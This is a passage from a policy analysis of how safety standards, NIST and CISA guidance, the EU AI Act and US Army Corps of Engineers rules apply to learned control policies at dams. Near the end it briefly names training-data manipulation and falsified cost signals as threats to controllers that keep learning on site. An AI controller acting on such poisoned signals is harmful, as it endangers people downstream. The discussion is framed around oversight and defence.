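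NIST's planned guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure will cover energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). NIST is also revising the underlying framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on machine learning, with comments open until 18 December. The draft sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur, among other criteria, so it could give utilities and vendors a common vocabulary for falsified costs. NIST also plans new guidance on responding to AI incidents. Participants in its workshop warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

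Functional safety engineering deals with equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe. Its main international standard for programmable equipment, IEC 61508, grades safety functions on four levels. For a function in continuous use, level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 at most one in 100 million. Showing from operation alone that a policy meets level 1 would take 34 years without a dangerous failure, and level 4 would take about 34,000 years, by the same calculation used for flood-free years.

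Engineers normally show that software is safe by following the standard's methods for specifying, writing and checking it, not by waiting to see whether it fails. These methods are hard to apply to a neural network, whose rules nobody wrote. The standard's 2010 edition recommended against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above. In 2024 the international standards bodies published a technical report on AI and functional safety, which discusses possible methods but sets no requirements. CISA and its partners say that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for infrastructure.

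A learned policy that only advises operators falls outside functional-safety certification in most designs, provided that other equipment performs the safety function. A policy that controls releases directly can also stay uncertified if, for example, conventional equipment enforces a written release deadline and engineers certify that equipment by established methods. Shields and similar safety layers would fit this arrangement only if their software were simple enough to check.

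### Changing the release plan of an American dam

Where the Corps of Engineers sets a dam's flood rules, they are legally binding on the utility. The Flood Control Act of 1944 gives the Corps authority over flood storage at reservoirs built wholly or partly with federal money for flood control, including reservoirs it does not own, such as Folsom. Each reservoir has an approved plan, and changing how it releases water requires a public meeting and the Corps's approval.

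These rules date from long before learned policies, and they apply to changes in releases regardless of the software involved. If advisory software recommends holding water above the level that the plan allows in January because no storm is forecast, a dispatcher who follows the recommendation breaks the plan, even though a person made the decision. An automatic controller that chooses only among the releases the plan already allows might not require a revision to the plan, but the Corps would probably still want a say before software moved the gates.

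The AI Act and the CISA guidance both put more emphasis than the Corps's procedure on who or what gives the command. Neither approach is enough alone. The Corps's procedure would involve people downstream in deciding how much flood risk to accept, but it was not designed to test whether a neural network behaves sensibly in a storm unlike any in its training data.

Getting a new manual approved can be slow, as it was at Lake Mendocino, but the Corps let managers there use forecasts in the meantime by allowing temporary departures from the old plan. A utility could ask for a similar trial of a learned adviser. A private hydropower dam may also need a licence from FERC, as Taum Sauk did, and a learned policy would have to respect that licence's limits on lake levels and flows.

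### Too weak or too heavy

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is building safeguards. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in. They want action now because changes will cost more once AI is built into the equipment.

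The dates in the AI Act partly support this argument, since the exemption for older systems gives private operators an incentive to install a controller before the deadline. In the United States, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report of 17 November 2026, also recommends more government action. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration include stronger baseline cybersecurity for infrastructure. The report focuses mainly on attackers who use AI, which is a danger to utilities whether or not the utilities use learned policies.

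IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 companies in Europe lobbied for a two-year pause on the high-risk AI rules, largely because the guidance and standards they needed did not exist. They got a 16-month delay. In the amendment, the European Union accepted that the burden was heavier than expected and that the old definition of a safety component risked covering too many systems.

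The companies had a good case on timing, since a provider can hardly design a controller to meet unpublished standards. Their case against the duties themselves is weaker, because a dam owner would need risk management, documentation and human oversight anyway. RLCore already agrees limits with operators and lets them override its agents at water plants in Canada, where the EU's rules do not apply. The cost of compliance would be a greater burden for a small utility that wants an advisory system for one reservoir, particularly if it can't tell from the draft guidelines whether the duties apply.

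### What the rules leave out

None of these texts specifies a flood that a learned policy must be able to handle or a maximum failure rate. The AI Act requires accuracy and robustness but does not specify how many years of simulated or recorded data would demonstrate them at a dam, and the CISA guidance mentions only that rare safety-related cases are hard to capture in data. A European standard may eventually fill the gap. Until then, a provider could test a policy on data from thirty ordinary years, document the test properly and plausibly claim to have met the Act's requirements.

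The rules cover attacks on learning only in general terms. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate measures against the manipulation of training data, and CISA and its partners tell operators to include such manipulation in their threat planning. Both could apply to falsified costs, but neither specifically addresses the cost signal of a controller that keeps learning on site, or asks operators to recalculate each cost from a separate gauge. The agencies also encourage operators to keep updating their models with new plant data and to validate the models in simulation before deployment.
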